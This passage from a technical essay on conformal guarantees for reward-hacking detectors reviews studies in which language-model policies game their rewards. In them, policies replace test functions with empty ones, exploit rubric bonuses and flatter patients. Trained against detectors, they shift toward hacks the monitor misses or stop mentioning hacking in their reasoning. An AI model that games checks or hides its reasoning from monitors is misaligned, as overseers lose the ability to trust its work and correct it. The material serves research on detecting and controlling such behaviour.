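Moya and colleagues call the first term "correctness-to-hack leakage". It is positive when the changes that favour correct responses over rejected ones also favour hacks over correct ones. The other term, "hack bias", is never negative. It arises because hacks contribute to each update in proportion to their share of the accepted responses.

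In the simplest case, one prompt has three possible responses, one in each group, and each response has its own parameter that sets its probability relative to the others. The leakage is then −1 and the hack bias is 2q, so the hacked share grows only if hacks already make up more than half of accepted responses. In a language model, all responses share parameters, so the leakage can be positive, and the hacked share can then grow even when hacks are rare.

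Growth can reinforce itself, because a larger q increases the hack bias if the gradients stay the same. But the gradients also change during training, so the condition describes only the current policy, not how far the growth will go.

The bounds within each class would still hold if only the share of hacked runs increased. But the updates that increase it also change parameters that honest runs depend on, and they favour the hacks that earn the most reward, so honest behaviour and the mixture of hacks are likely to change too.

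In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) show how quickly this can happen. They trained Qwen3-4B to follow instructions or to answer health questions, with a second language model grading each answer against a list of criteria, called a rubric. They added a bonus for answers with a planted feature, such as certain words or praise of the answer itself. They also recorded the grade without the bonus, which let them date the start of hacking. They defined the start as the first training step at which the gap between the rewards with and without the bonus was large and many high-scoring answers contained the feature.

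Hacking began in six of the eight combinations of feature and task, at steps ranging from 68 to 478. In five of those six, use of the shortcut rose by at least 40% over the next 100 steps. The exception was a strict output format, which Qwen3-4B could produce in only 66% of attempts even when asked to. On the instruction-following task, the model started to exploit the bonus for certain words at step 116, but the bonus for praising its own answer only at step 478. The model tended to exploit features sooner if they accompanied good answers early in training, although six runs are too few to establish a precise relationship.

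None of the runs showed hacking in the first 60 steps. A developer who collected a calibration set during those steps would have had no examples of the hacks that later became common, and so could not have bounded how often the detector would miss them.

Ordinary training also changed the model. After it was trained on health questions without any planted bonus, its score on a health benchmark rose from 42.8 to 47.4, and its score on a writing benchmark fell from 4.5 to 4.1. Wang and colleagues did not test whether a detector's scores for honest answers also changed, but such a change could plausibly make the false-alarm rate drift even if the policy never hacks.

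### Failures on new data

Researchers have measured what happens when calibration and test data differ, but mostly by changing the task, the benchmark or the type of attack. These experiments don't follow one policy through training, so they are only a proxy for policy drift. They also don't concern reward hacking.

In *Conformal Certification of Reasoning Trace Prefixes*, Cheung, Veeraraghavan and colleagues (2026) calibrate a method that keeps the steps of a model's solution before the first suspicious one and discards the rest. They aim for the kept part to contain an error in at most 5% of cases. When they trained and calibrated the method on arithmetic expressions and tested it on school word problems, the rate was 14.8%. With the two kinds of problem swapped, it was 5.1%.

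Only about 8.3% of the arithmetic solutions contain any error, so a method that kept every solution whole would have had that same rate, which makes the 5.1% less reassuring. The rarity of errors may also help explain the 14.8%. A lenient threshold was enough to meet the 5% target on arithmetic, but it was too lenient for word problems, where errors are about twice as common per step.

The SCOPE method, which decides when a language-model judge should abstain, failed in a similar way when Badshah and colleagues calibrated its thresholds on one benchmark and used them on another. The target was for at most 10% of the verdicts the judge gave to be wrong. The table shows the results for thresholds calibrated on RewardBench and used on MT-Bench, which is harder for these judges.

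| Judge | RewardBench: pairs judged / verdicts wrong | MT-Bench: pairs judged / verdicts wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 59.0% / 9.8% | 59.6% / 15.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 89.1% / 9.9% | 87.6% / 18.3% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 98.2% / 9.8% | 98.0% / 19.3% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 93.3% / 9.8% | 91.7% / 18.9% |

On a third benchmark, Chatbot Arena, the same thresholds gave error rates of 14.9% to 20.3%. Thresholds from the two harder benchmarks were too cautious on RewardBench, with error rates of 3.5% to 6.7%. Thresholds transferred between MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena, which are about equally difficult, gave error rates of 7.9% to 12.2%. A small change in the data may therefore have little effect on the error rate, but a developer can't tell from the threshold whether a change is small.

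The results for tool calls were more mixed. Rahman and colleagues set a 2% limit on manipulated arguments that the detector lets through, and tested thresholds on eight changes of attack or model without recalibrating. Separate thresholds for each role an argument can play, such as a payment's recipient or an email's text, stayed within the limit in all eight, though Rahman and colleagues do not call this a guarantee. A single conformal threshold for all arguments stayed within it in about 57% of cases. The separate thresholds also blocked or altered 31% of legitimate arguments.

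In another test, the attacker's text no longer appeared word for word in the material the agent read. This change targeted the detector, so it was harsher than ordinary drift. A fixed threshold set on ordinary attacks then let through 4.8% of attacks on average and 60% in the worst case. The change also moved the ROC curve, lowering the detector's AUROC from 0.76 to 0.39. A new threshold brought the detector back within budget but interfered with 84% of legitimate arguments.

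### Warning signs without labels

Some changes are visible before anyone labels a new run. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (Li, 2026) calibrated language models to sort network traffic into five categories, then tested them on traffic from a different dataset. The calibrated method rules out each category that fits the input poorly, and it should rarely rule out all five. In 12 tests with six models, it ruled out all five for 96% to 100% of inputs. It also ruled out the correct category every time, even though two of the models ranked that category first for 77% to 78% of inputs. Their confidence on the new data was too low to pass thresholds set on familiar data.

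In a reward-hacking detector, a surge of unfamiliar runs, for which the two tests rule out both "honest" and "hack", can show that more has changed than the frequency of hacks. If the tests wrongly rule out "honest" for at most 5% of honest runs and "hack" for at most 10% of hacks, then at most 10% of runs should be unfamiliar on average, whatever the share of hacks. So if 20% of a large batch are unfamiliar and the calibration sets were large, the honest runs or the hacks themselves must have changed. A detector with only a single suspicion score often can't reveal such a surge.

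Other signs, such as the number of flags, are easier to collect but harder to interpret. In the table of three changes, the detector flags 62 of 1,000 runs before any change. If honest runs start to score 0.77 higher, it flags 200, of which 13 are hacks. It also flags 200 if hacks rise from 2% to about 25% of runs and nothing else changes, but then 163 of them are hacks. A rise in flags could therefore mean either that the detector is flagging more honest runs or that the policy is hacking more often. Auditing 20 flagged runs would almost certainly show which.

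The absence of a warning is even weaker evidence. In the SCOPE tests, the error rate was six to ten percentage points higher on MT-Bench than on RewardBench, but the share of pairs that each judge decided differed by at most two points. A developer who monitored only that share would not have noticed the increase in errors.

Changes in the hacks are the hardest to notice. When hacks score 1 lower in the example, the miss rate rises from 10% to 39%, but the number of flags per 1,000 runs falls only from 62 to 54. That drop is within ordinary sampling variation. If a new kind of hack had the same distribution of scores as honest runs, no statistic computed from the scores alone could distinguish the two.

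## Can reweighting, recalibration or online adjustment restore the guarantee?

Old labels stay correct when the policy changes. Whether a run is a hack depends on the task, the grader and what happened in the run, so replacing run_tests() with an empty function is a hack whichever policy does it. Only the frequency of each kind of run changes. If developers can calculate that change, they can, in principle, correct the threshold without labelling new runs.

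### Reweighting old runs

A run's likelihood ratio, w, is its probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. A language model gives a probability to every token it writes, so the developer can compute w by passing a saved run through both models, dividing the new model's probability by the old model's for each token the policy wrote, and multiplying the results. The probabilities of the test machine's replies cancel out because they are the same whichever policy issued the commands.

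Weighted conformal prediction, which Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, credits to a 2019 paper by Tibshirani and colleagues, adds up these ratios where the ordinary rule counts runs. For a new run with score s, compute

p = (w of the new run + total w of honest calibration runs scoring at or above s) / (w of the new run + total w of all honest calibration runs)

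and flag the run if p ≤ α. If every w is 1, this is the ordinary rule.

Suppose we pool the n honest calibration runs with one new honest run and don't know which is the new one. Under exchangeability, each run is equally likely to be it. When the policy has changed, a run's chance of being the new one is instead proportional to its w, and this is the only change to the proof. The rule flags runs from the top of the ranking only while their chances add up to at most α, so it flags a new honest run with probability at most α. Restricting to honest runs multiplies every w by the same constant, which cancels.

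Suppose the old policy commented on the test files in 10% of its honest runs, the new one does so in 50%, and nothing else has changed. Runs with a comment then have w = 5, and the others have w = 5/9. Suppose also that 20 of 200 honest calibration runs contain a comment and that these have the 20 highest scores. With α = 5%, the unweighted rule flags a run if at most nine calibration runs score at least as high. It flags a new honest run with a comment with probability 10/21, and half of the new honest runs have one, so the false-alarm rate is about 24%. The weighted rule flags a run with a comment only if at most one calibration run scores at least as high, since (5 + 5)/205 = 4.9%. This lowers the false-alarm rate to half of 2/21, or 4.8%.

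The guarantee requires exact ratios. An outside evaluator usually can't compute them, and a developer has to include any hidden reasoning the model wrote and any change in the mix of tasks. The old policy must also have been able to produce every run the new one produces. If the old policy never commented on test files, its runs contain no information about the scores of runs that do.

The rule can't flag a run that is much more likely under the new policy, however suspicious the run looks. In the example, a run with w = 50 has p of at least 50/250, or 20%. For the same reason, the test against labelled hacks can't clear the run, so a detector that uses both tests sends it to a person. This is a sensible way to treat unfamiliar behaviour, but after a large policy change the detector sends most runs to a person.

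### How small changes use up the sample

Unequal weights make a calibration set less informative. The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted runs it is worth:

effective sample size = (sum of w)² / (sum of w²).

The 200 runs in the example are worth about 72, because half of the total weight falls on 20 of them.

Long runs make the problem far worse. Suppose the new policy diverges from the old one by 0.001 nats per token. This divergence is the average natural logarithm of the likelihood ratio, so a typical token is about 0.1% more probable under the new policy than under the old. Over 5,000 tokens, the divergence adds up to 5 nats. If the logarithm of a whole run's likelihood ratio w is normally distributed, its variance v is twice the divergence, or 10. Under the old policy, the average of w is 1 and the average of w² is eᵛ, so reweighting multiplies the effective sample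 size by e⁻ᵛ, here e⁻¹⁰. This reduces ten thousand labelled runs to an effective sample of about half a run.

| Tokens per run, at 0.001 nats each | Share of the sample left | Old runs needed to be worth 100 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 500 | 37% | 270 |
| 2,500 | 0.7% | 15,000 |
| 5,000 | 0.0045% | 2.2 million |

A developer who computes the effective sample size from real runs might not notice how bad this is, because the formula never gives less than 1 and the rare runs that should carry nearly all the weight are probably missing from the sample.

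### Effective sample sizes in a Wordle experiment

*A gated Wordle testbed for hacking-vs-benign attribution from logs* (August 2026) measured the loss for policies that hack a reward. In Wordle, a player guesses a secret word and learns after each guess which letters are right. The experiment used Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small language model, and a fixed list of 156 words, so the likelihood ratios were exact. The flawed reward gave too much credit for correct letters in the wrong position. A policy counted as a certified hacker if it scored higher than the policies' common starting model on this reward and lower on a true score for solving games quickly.

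The reference policy played 2,000 games. It picked a word at random in 15% of its moves, so that it could produce any move another policy might make. The table gives the effective sample size of those games for each of the other policies.

| New policy | Effective sample size, as a share of 2,000 games |
| --- | --- |
| Harmless drift (same reward, slightly different training) | 0.64 |
| Trained on the flawed reward, but did not hack | 0.48 |
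| Worse at the game and at the flawed reward | 0.12 |
| Best harmless improvement | 0.03 |
| Three certified hackers | 0.00 |

Reweighting worked well for the policy with harmless drift, predicting an average score of 0.397 on the flawed reward, compared with 0.385 to 0.401 in direct tests. For the three hackers, the 2,000 games had an effective sample size of fewer than ten. One hacker took longer over its games than the starting model but solved more of them (64.5% against 53.0%), so a developer who looked only at the solve rate would have seen an improvement.

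These weights collapsed within the six guesses that a Wordle game allows, and an agent makes far more decisions than that in a long run. But the hackers may have been unusually far from the reference policy. They were made by training the model to imitate a scripted player that exploited the reward, after seven attempts to produce hacking through reinforcement learning had failed. Hacking that emerges gradually could stay closer to the reference policy. The study also used a single random seed, and all the hackers exploited the same flaw.

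A collapse doesn't show that a policy is hacking, since the best harmless policy also fell below the study's reliability limit of 0.05. The study compared one hacking policy with a harmless policy whose weights varied about as much, and tested six statistics of the weights. None met the preset criterion of tracking hacking more closely than distance from the reference policy.

### Estimating the ratios from a summary

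A threshold depends only on scores, so a developer might try to reweight by a few features of each run instead of its full text. This loses far less of the sample, but it adds the assumption that, among runs with the same features, the share of hacks and the distribution of scores stay the same. A policy that learns a new hack with ordinary-looking features violates this assumption.

*Range-GRPO* (Lee, Noh and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach during training. A language-model judge reduces each response to a few features, and a classifier learns to distinguish the original policy's responses from the current policy's. The classifier's output provides estimated ratios, which determine an interval of plausible rewards for each response. Training gives less weight to the difference between two responses if either interval is wide. The intervals have their nominal coverage only if the relation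 between features and true reward stays about the same.

The method improved average accuracy on reasoning benchmarks by 5.2% over the best competing method, and by 7.0% on benchmarks unlike the training data. These gains show that the intervals are useful for training, but not that they contain the true reward as often as they should. Range-GRPO also places no new limit on how far the policy can move.

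Leong's experiments show that estimated ratios can fail badly. The experiments tested four classifiers that detect harmful prompts under three kinds of change in the prompts. Leong trained a simple model to separate old inputs from new ones using the classifiers' internal representations, which have 768 to 4,096 dimensions. Leong then limited the resulting ratios to between 0.1 and 10. For three of the four classifiers, the separation was perfect, so every calibration input got the minimum weight of 0.1.

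With Llama Guard 3 and paraphrased harmful prompts, the conformal method kept the correct label for about 18% of inputs, against a target of 90%, and reweighting raised this to only 19%. All the weights were equal, which is the same as using no weights. Equal weights also gave the effective sample size its best possible value, 300 out of 300, so a developer who checked only that number would have concluded that little had changed.

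The estimates can also indicate a change where there is none. Leong randomly split unchanged data for one classifier into "old" and "new" halves. The model separated the halves with 94% accuracy on its training data but did little better than chance on held-out data, and the effective sample size still fell from 300 to 147.

Compressing the representations to 32 dimensions helped on one kind of change, a switch to real jailbreak prompts, where the share of correct labels kept rose from 56% to 89% for Llama Guard and from 69% to 90% for ShieldGemma. Leong did not measure how often the method abstained, so the improvement may have come partly from ruling out fewer labels. The calibration inputs were all harmless and the later ones all harmful, so the test mixed a change in wording with a change in class. Leong calls the method a heuristic without a guarantee.

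### When the policy has learned from the calibration runs

Weighted conformal prediction treats the new policy as fixed in advance, but in training the new policy may depend on the same runs that the developer uses for calibration. *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning* (Guo, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) calls this feedback covariate shift.

Suppose a calibration set includes a subtle hack that the detector missed, and the developer also trains the policy against that run. The new policy is less likely to repeat the hack, so the run's weight w falls and it hardly counts towards the weighted miss rate. But the developer does not train against equally subtle hacks that nobody labelled. The estimated miss rate is therefore too low, for the same reason that a model does better on its training data than on new data.

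An exact correction requires summing over every order in which the data could have arrived. A run's weight is the total probability of the orders in which it comes last, divided by the total probability of all orders. With 20 calibration runs and one new run, there are about 5 × 10¹⁹ orders, and each would in principle require retraining the policy on the runs in that order. Guo and colleagues approximate the weights by tabulating the probability of each run under each past policy, then rescaling the table until every row and column sums to 1. They show that if a single fixed policy produced all the calibration runs, the exact weights are the likelihood ratios divided by their total.

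A simpler precaution is to keep the calibration runs out of training altogether, including indirect use. If the detector's flags change the rewards, its threshold passes information from the calibration set to the policy, and the developer needs a new calibration set for the next policy.

### Limiting how far the policy moves

Instead of correcting for whatever policy training produces, a developer can limit the policy to changes that the old data can check. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, start from an old policy π₀ whose average loss is known to be acceptable and a newly trained policy π. They deploy a mixture of the two, which gives each run x a probability proportional to

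min(π(x), β × π₀(x)).

A small cap β keeps the mixture close to the old policy, and raising β lets it approach the new one. The procedure for choosing β starts with a small value and raises it step by step. Each step estimates the average loss from reweighted old runs, adding the largest possible loss for the unseen next run. The procedure stops before this estimate exceeds the target.

Suppose the old policy hacks in 0.1% of runs and the new one in 40%. With β = 5, the cap lowers the hacks' share from 40% to 0.5%, then about 0.8% after rescaling. The cap would restrict an honest technique in the same way if the old policy had used it equally rarely.

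Capping the ratios also prevents much of the collapse. In the earlier example with a divergence of 5 nats, 10,000 old runs were equivalent to half a run for the new policy. For a mixture with β = 10, they are equivalent to about 530 runs. To sample from the mixture, the developer can generate runs with the new policy and accept each with probability 10/w, or always if w is below 10. About 30% of runs pass, so the developer must generate roughly three runs for each one accepted. Rejecting a finished run doesn't undo what the agent did, so this method suits training in a sandbox better than work on real systems.

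The guarantee is an average one, and it has an extra term. If losses lie between 0 and B, the expected loss is at most

α + max(α, B − α) × ε,

where ε limits the average relative change in β when one calibration run is replaced. With α = 5%, B = 1 and ε = 2%, the bound is 6.9%. The proof assumes that the old policy meets the target, that the mix of tasks stays the same, and that the developer knows every policy's probabilities and uses the exact weights over all orders. Because those weights are intractable, Prinster and colleagues approximate them by treating all past policies as one mixture.

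This bounds a property of the policy rather than of the detector. A developer could include the detector by setting the loss to 1 for each hack the detector clears, but this would bound undetected hacks as a share of all runs, not as a share of hacks, which is the miss rate.

Prinster and colleagues didn't test reward hacking. In their closest experiment, a language model with 14 million parameters proposed sequences of 32 tokens, some of which broke a feasibility rule. The infeasible share rose above 80% without the cap but stayed under control with it. Moderate limits led to slightly better sequences, because the model wasted fewer attempts. But those limits allowed more than 60% of sequences to be infeasible, far more than a developer would accept for hacking.

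Guo and colleagues aim for a high-probability guarantee. They start with a finite set of candidate policies, such as one model at several sampling temperatures. They estimate each policy's loss and add a margin large enough to cover the worst underestimate in the set. The developer may deploy any candidate whose estimate plus margin is below the target. If none qualifies, the developer returns to a policy known to be safe. The chance of deploying a policy whose loss exceeds the target is then at most δ, but only in the limit of many rounds.

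The proof also requires the policies to stabilize in a certain sense and every action to keep some minimum probability. The minimum is reasonable when there are five possible actions, but if a 5,000-token run counts as one action, it is too small to offer practical protection.

In tests on breast-cancer diagnosis, stock selection and safety questions for a language model, the method had the lowest risk of those compared and met its targets about as often as intended. The language-model test is the most relevant, because the system could decline to answer and the target was at most 10% errors among the questions it answered. However, Guo and colleagues fixed the sequence of checkpoints for that test in advance, so the policy never learned from the calibration data, unlike in the two smaller tasks.

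### Adjusting the threshold after each error

Adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès introduced in 2021, makes no assumption about how the data change. Applied to false alarms, it adjusts the threshold θ after every honest run:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ + γ(fₜ − α),

where fₜ is 1 if the detector flagged the run and 0 if it didn't, and γ is a step size. With α = 5% and γ = 1, a false alarm raises the threshold by 0.95 points and a correctly cleared run lowers it by 0.05.

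Adding up the changes over T honest runs shows that the false-alarm rate in that period was exactly

α + (θ at the end − θ at the start)/(γT).

If scores run from 0 to 100, the threshold can't drift far outside that range, because the detector flags nothing when the threshold is above 100 and everything when it is below 0. After 10,000 honest runs with γ = 1, the false-alarm rate is within about one percentage point of 5%, whatever the policy did.

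This guarantee covers only the long-run average, so the false-alarm rate can be far too high for a while. In the last section's example, an update added 10 points to every honest run's score and raised the false-alarm rate to 15%. The threshold then rises by only about 0.1 points per honest run at first, so it takes more than 100 honest runs to offset the shift. If the trainer penalized those false alarms, flagging too few runs later doesn't undo the effect on the policy.

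The method also needs a correct label, hacking or not, for each run it learns from. If people audited every run to get these labels, they wouldn't need the detector's verdicts. They could instead audit a random sample and update the threshold only on those runs, but the threshold would then adapt more slowly.

Kotte tested static and adaptive thresholds in 16 transfers, calibrating each threshold on one dataset and using it on another. The target was an average loss of at most 10% on the cases the language model answered. Static thresholds missed this target in 14 of the 16 transfers, and so did adaptive thresholds at all seven step sizes. In the other two transfers, the model abstained on almost every case.

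These tests were severe. The average loss without abstention was 40% to 84%, so the abstention floor meant that any method had to decline at least a third of the cases. Results were much better under gradual change. When Kotte split datasets by their original order to imitate drift over time, static thresholds missed the target in 15 of 25 configurations and adaptive thresholds missed it in 1 of 25.

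The adaptive method's update rule, as printed, is puzzling because it lowers the answering threshold after high losses, which would make the model answer more often. If the experiments used that rule, the failures in the 14 transfers are weak evidence about adaptive methods in general.

Kotte's impossibility result, which doesn't depend on the experiments, concerns procedures that observe the outcome only for cases they accept. If the data can change arbitrarily, no such procedure can guarantee its error rate at all times and still accept cases with positive probability. Abstaining gives the procedure no information about whether conditions have changed, so it can detect a change only by accepting cases, and those may be the ones it gets wrong. A monitor that saw every outcome didn't violate the target in any of the 16 transfers, because it certified none of them. On easier data, it accepted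 65% to 97% of cases.

People review the runs on which a reward-hacking detector abstains, so outcomes are missing only for the runs it decides alone. If nobody checks the runs it clears, an adaptive threshold is never adjusted for the hacks the detector misses. Random audits of cleared runs supply some of the missing outcomes.

### Labelling fresh runs

The most direct way to restore the guarantee is to label new runs from the current policy and recalibrate on them. If the policy then stays fixed and the tasks come from the same source, exchangeability holds and all the earlier guarantees apply. This works well for a released model, which might need one new calibration set per version.

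During training, labelling quickly takes too much time to be practical. The table is based on 100 checkpoints, 15 minutes per label, 5% bounds and the smallest calibration sets that allow any threshold.

| Guarantee | Runs to label per checkpoint | Hours for 100 checkpoints |
| --- | --- | --- |
| False alarms, on average | 19 | 475 |
| False alarms, 95% confidence at each checkpoint | 59 | 1,475 |
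| False alarms, 95% confidence at all 100 together | 149 | 3,725 |
| Misses, 95% confidence at each checkpoint, if 2% of runs are hacks | 2,950 | 73,750 |

The last row assumes that people label randomly chosen runs until they have found 59 hacks. A larger set of hacks would allow less extreme thresholds. Replacing human labels with a strong automatic check would reduce the labeling effort, but the bounds would then depend on the check's accuracy.

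Each calibration is also done on a policy that the next update replaces. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025) add a margin to account for the update in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*. They studied a car whose movements affect how a pedestrian walks. After each change to the car's plan, they collected new runs and calibrated a distance from the predicted path that the pedestrian stayed within 90% of the time. Before the next change, they increased this distance by the size of the change multiplied by a limit on how strongly the pedestrian could react. With 95% confidence in each round, the pedestrian still stays within this larger distance 90% of the time under the new plan.

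Each round used 1,000 new runs. With the margin, the distance was large enough at least as often as intended. With recalibration but no margin, the share of pedestrian paths within the distance fell to nearly zero in the early rounds and recovered only once the plan had settled. In a second test, with quadcopters and 200 runs per round, leaving out the margin caused no such failure, because the other aircraft hardly changed their behaviour.

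For a reward-hacking detector, the matching margin would be the most that one update can raise an honest run's suspicion score. A useful limit on this increase seems hard to prove for a language model, since a tiny change in its parameters can change one token, which can then change the rest of the run.

A developer could instead limit the divergence of each update. By the bound in the last section, the false-alarm rate rises by at most the total variation distance, which Pinsker's inequality limits to the square root of half the divergence in nats. To keep the increase to about one percentage point with this bound, the divergence must be at most 0.0002 nats for the whole run. At 5,000 tokens, that is 0.00000004 nats per token, or 1/25,000 of the small change in the earlier example.

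A developer with too few labels to recalibrate at every checkpoint can use an automatic monitor to decide when to do so. Leong compared the latest 100 or 200 scores with an earlier sample and raised an alarm when the two distributions differed too much. All 800 test streams eventually set off an alarm, after about 40 new inputs on average with the 100-score window. But in 106 of them, the alarm came before the change, or a matching stream without any change also set one off. The changes were also large, from harmless prompts to mostly harmful ones. Harmless prompts from a wider range of sources raised one monitor's false-alarm rate from 4.3% to 23.4%. *WATCH* reweights for mild changes in the inputs and raises an alarm for unexpected ones, with a controlled rate of false alarms.

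A new threshold can't repair a detector that no longer separates hacks from honest runs. Probes are particularly at risk because activations can change with every model update. In *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues shifted the input representations of safety classifiers by an angle of about one degree. The classifiers' AUROC fell from 85% to 50%, while their average confidence fell by only 14%. A developer would have to retrain a probe that failed this way before recalibrating it.

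## What can be guaranteed when the policy is trained against the detector?

Ordinary policy drift can raise or lower a detector's error rates, but training against the detector pushes the miss rate up. If flags reduce the reward, each update makes flagged behaviour rarer, while hacks the detector misses keep their full reward.

Suppose 99% of a policy's hacks overwrite the tests and 1% use a rarer trick. The detector catches every overwrite and misses every use of the rarer trick, so its miss rate is 1%. Suppose also that each update doubles the odds of the rarer trick relative to overwriting.

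| Updates | Miss rate |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 1% |
| 3 | 7% |
| 7 | 56% |
| 10 | 91% |
| 14 | 99% |

The 1% miss rate was correct when the developer measured it, and neither the detector nor its threshold has changed since. If the detector had missed a random 1% of each kind of hack, training could not have shifted the policy toward kinds that the detector misses more often, and the miss rate would have stayed at 1%.

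A bound still holds if the optimisation is weak. If training makes no run more than c times as probable as before, undetected hacks can become at most c times as common. Choosing the best of 16 attempts gives c = 16, because the chosen attempt can be an undetected hack only if at least one of the 16 is. If 2% of runs are hacks and the detector misses 1% of them, undetected hacks make up 0.02% of runs before selection and at most 0.32% after it. Reinforcement learning has no built-in limit on c. A behaviour that doubles in frequency at each of ten updates becomes 1,024 times as common, which would raise the bound in this example to about 20% of runs.

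### What happened when detectors set the reward

Wong and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B in three environments, ten times in each, with the data in a different order each time. One is the run_tests() environment from the first section. In another, the policy answers medical questions in which the patient suggests a diagnosis. It earns 1 point for agreeing with a physician's answer and half a point for agreeing with the patient when the patient is wrong. In the third, it writes short biographies for a reward that counts detail twice as heavily as accuracy, which encourages it to make up facts.

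On the programming problems, the detectors were a probe and a language-model judge, Qwen3 235B, both with thresholds set for 5% false alarms on validation data. Most runs still ended in reward hacking, even though a flag subtracted 3 points from the policy's reward, as much as passing the tests added.

The probe's threshold was wrong even before training began, because its validation data was unrelated to programming. The probe flagged 9.6% of honest programs instead of the intended 5%, and a version meant to flag 10% flagged 39.7%.

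Wong and colleagues also simulated detectors by randomly flipping some of the true labels. Simulated detectors with 90% and 70% accuracy did at least as well as the real ones, both at reducing hacking and at preserving the policy's ability to solve problems. The real judge was right on 86% of the validation examples and the probe on 76%.

A detector with 90% accuracy is enough because it makes hacking earn less than honest attempts. A hack earns 3.5 points if it escapes the detector and 0.5 if it is flagged, so it averages 0.8 when the detector catches 90% of hacks. An honest attempt averages about 1.25 if it succeeds 35% of the time and the detector wrongly flags 10% of attempts. At 70% accuracy, hacking earns more, with an average of 1.4 points against 0.65 for an honest attempt. A detector with random errors must be more than 82.5% accurate to remove the incentive to hack. It is a bad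 sign that the real detectors did no better than 70%.

In the first three runs with Qwen3 235B as the judge, Qwen's accuracy fell by 43% over training. Three judges not used in the training also became less accurate on the same runs. Accuracy fell by 34% for DeepSeek V4 Flash, 33% for Kimi K2.5 and 30% for GLM 5.1, with 95% intervals of roughly 15 to 20 points either side.

If these figures cover all responses, part of the loss may reflect a higher share of hacks. On the validation data, Qwen3 235B caught 67% of hacks and cleared 96.5% of honest responses, so its accuracy would fall from 86% to 67% if every response were a hack. A higher share of hacks can't explain the losses of Kimi and DeepSeek, which had caught 87% and 84% of hacks, because it would have lowered their accuracy by only about five and three points.

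Validation accuracy also poorly predicted which judge would work best in training. GLM 5.1 and Qwen3 235B had similar validation accuracy, at about 85% and 86%, but policies trained against GLM 5.1 solved 19.4% of test problems, compared with 12.7% for those trained against Qwen3 235B.

Google saw a similar result when training put direct pressure on a model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). In a small training run, not part of any production model, hacking-related terms became 61% less frequent, while solution features associated with hacking became 26% more frequent. The share of hacks that the reasoning didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without this pressure, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant.

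If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. Openly discussed hacks fell only from 89 to 80, while silent ones rose from 11 to 46. A detector that relied on open discussion could have kept its miss rate within a 15% limit at the start but would have far exceeded that limit at the end.

This loss matters because written reasoning is valuable evidence. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) found that a detector that reads a model's reasoning can be far more effective than one that sees only its actions and outputs.

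### A bound for every change within a set distance

Robust conformal prediction assumes that an adversary will alter each new input to cause an error, but only within a fixed distance. Applied to the miss rate, the method finds the lowest suspicion score that any alteration within that distance could give each labelled hack. It then uses those lowest scores in the test against hacks:

p₁ = (1 + number of labelled hacks whose lowest reachable score is at or below s) / (m + 1),

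where s is the new run's score and m is the number of labelled hacks. The detector clears the run only if p₁ ≤ α₁.

The proof adds one step to the ordinary one. The altered hack can't score below the lowest reachable score of the original, so if the rule clears the altered hack, it would also clear a run with that lowest score. If the original hack is exchangeable with the labelled ones, its lowest reachable score is exchangeable with theirs, and by the rank argument the chance that the rule clears a run with that score is at most α₁. The bound therefore holds for every alteration within the distance, including one chosen with full knowledge of the detector.

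In the earlier example with 41 labelled hacks and a 10% limit, the detector cleared runs that scored below 55. If an alteration can lower a hack's score by at most 20 points, the detector can clear only runs that score below 35 to stay within the same limit. If an alteration can lower the score by 60 points, the detector can't clear any runs.

Allowing for a drop in the hacks' scores means clearing fewer honest runs. With the bell-curve scores, where honest runs follow N(0,1) and hacks follow N(2,1), the ordinary clearing threshold of 0.718 clears 748 of 980 honest runs. A threshold that allows for a drop of 1 clears 381, and one that allows for a drop of 2 clears 98.

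*Verifiably Robust Conformal Prediction* (Jeary, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) proves this guarantee for classifiers and for models that predict numbers. The method uses verification software to compute limits on a neural network's output over all inputs within the distance. It can apply these limits during calibration, as above, or when judging each new input. In tests on images and reinforcement-learning environments, the method included the correct answer at least as often as intended.

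An earlier method by Gendler and colleagues averages the score over many randomly perturbed copies of the input, which limits how much a small change can affect it. Jeary and colleagues report that the method's formal guarantee was invalid because it ignored the sampling error in the average. Yan and colleagues corrected this error in 2023, but the corrected method often couldn't rule out any label. A detector with that problem would send every run to a person. *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* (2025) reduces the computation by using a single perturbed copy.

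*Probabilistically robust conformal prediction* (2023) relaxes the requirement to get a better tradeoff. It assumes that the alterations are drawn from a known distribution and covers only a chosen proportion of them. That may suit sensor noise, but it seems wrong for training against the detector, which would favour the uncovered alterations.

### What is a small change to a program?

Jeary and colleagues measure distance between lists of numbers. For a picture, this could be the largest change in any pixel, and a small enough change leaves the picture showing the same thing. In a program, a small edit can matter more than a large one. Replacing n with n + 1 in one line can make a correct program wrong, while renaming every variable doesn't change what the program does.

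Computing the lowest reachable score is also hard. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a 5,000-token transcript has about 250 million neighbours that differ in one token and about 3 × 10¹⁶ that differ in two. A developer can't run a language-model judge on all of them. Scoring a sample of them finds some low scores, but the guarantee requires a proven lower bound.

*Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks* (2025) avoids the search by using networks whose output can change by at most a fixed multiple of the change in the input. Most reward-hacking detectors are general-purpose language models, which have no useful limit of this kind. A limit based on the distance between transcripts would not be enough for a probe, because its score also depends on the policy's activations. Training changes those activations, so even identical transcripts can get different scores.

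A developer could instead measure distance by behaviour and treat two programs as identical if they give the same output on every input. The lowest score is then easy to find for a detector that uses only behaviour. Held-out tests, for example, give the same result for every rewrite of a program that preserves its behaviour and runs within the time limit. Such rewrites therefore can't raise the tests' miss rate, but the policy can still raise it by learning a hack that behaves differently.

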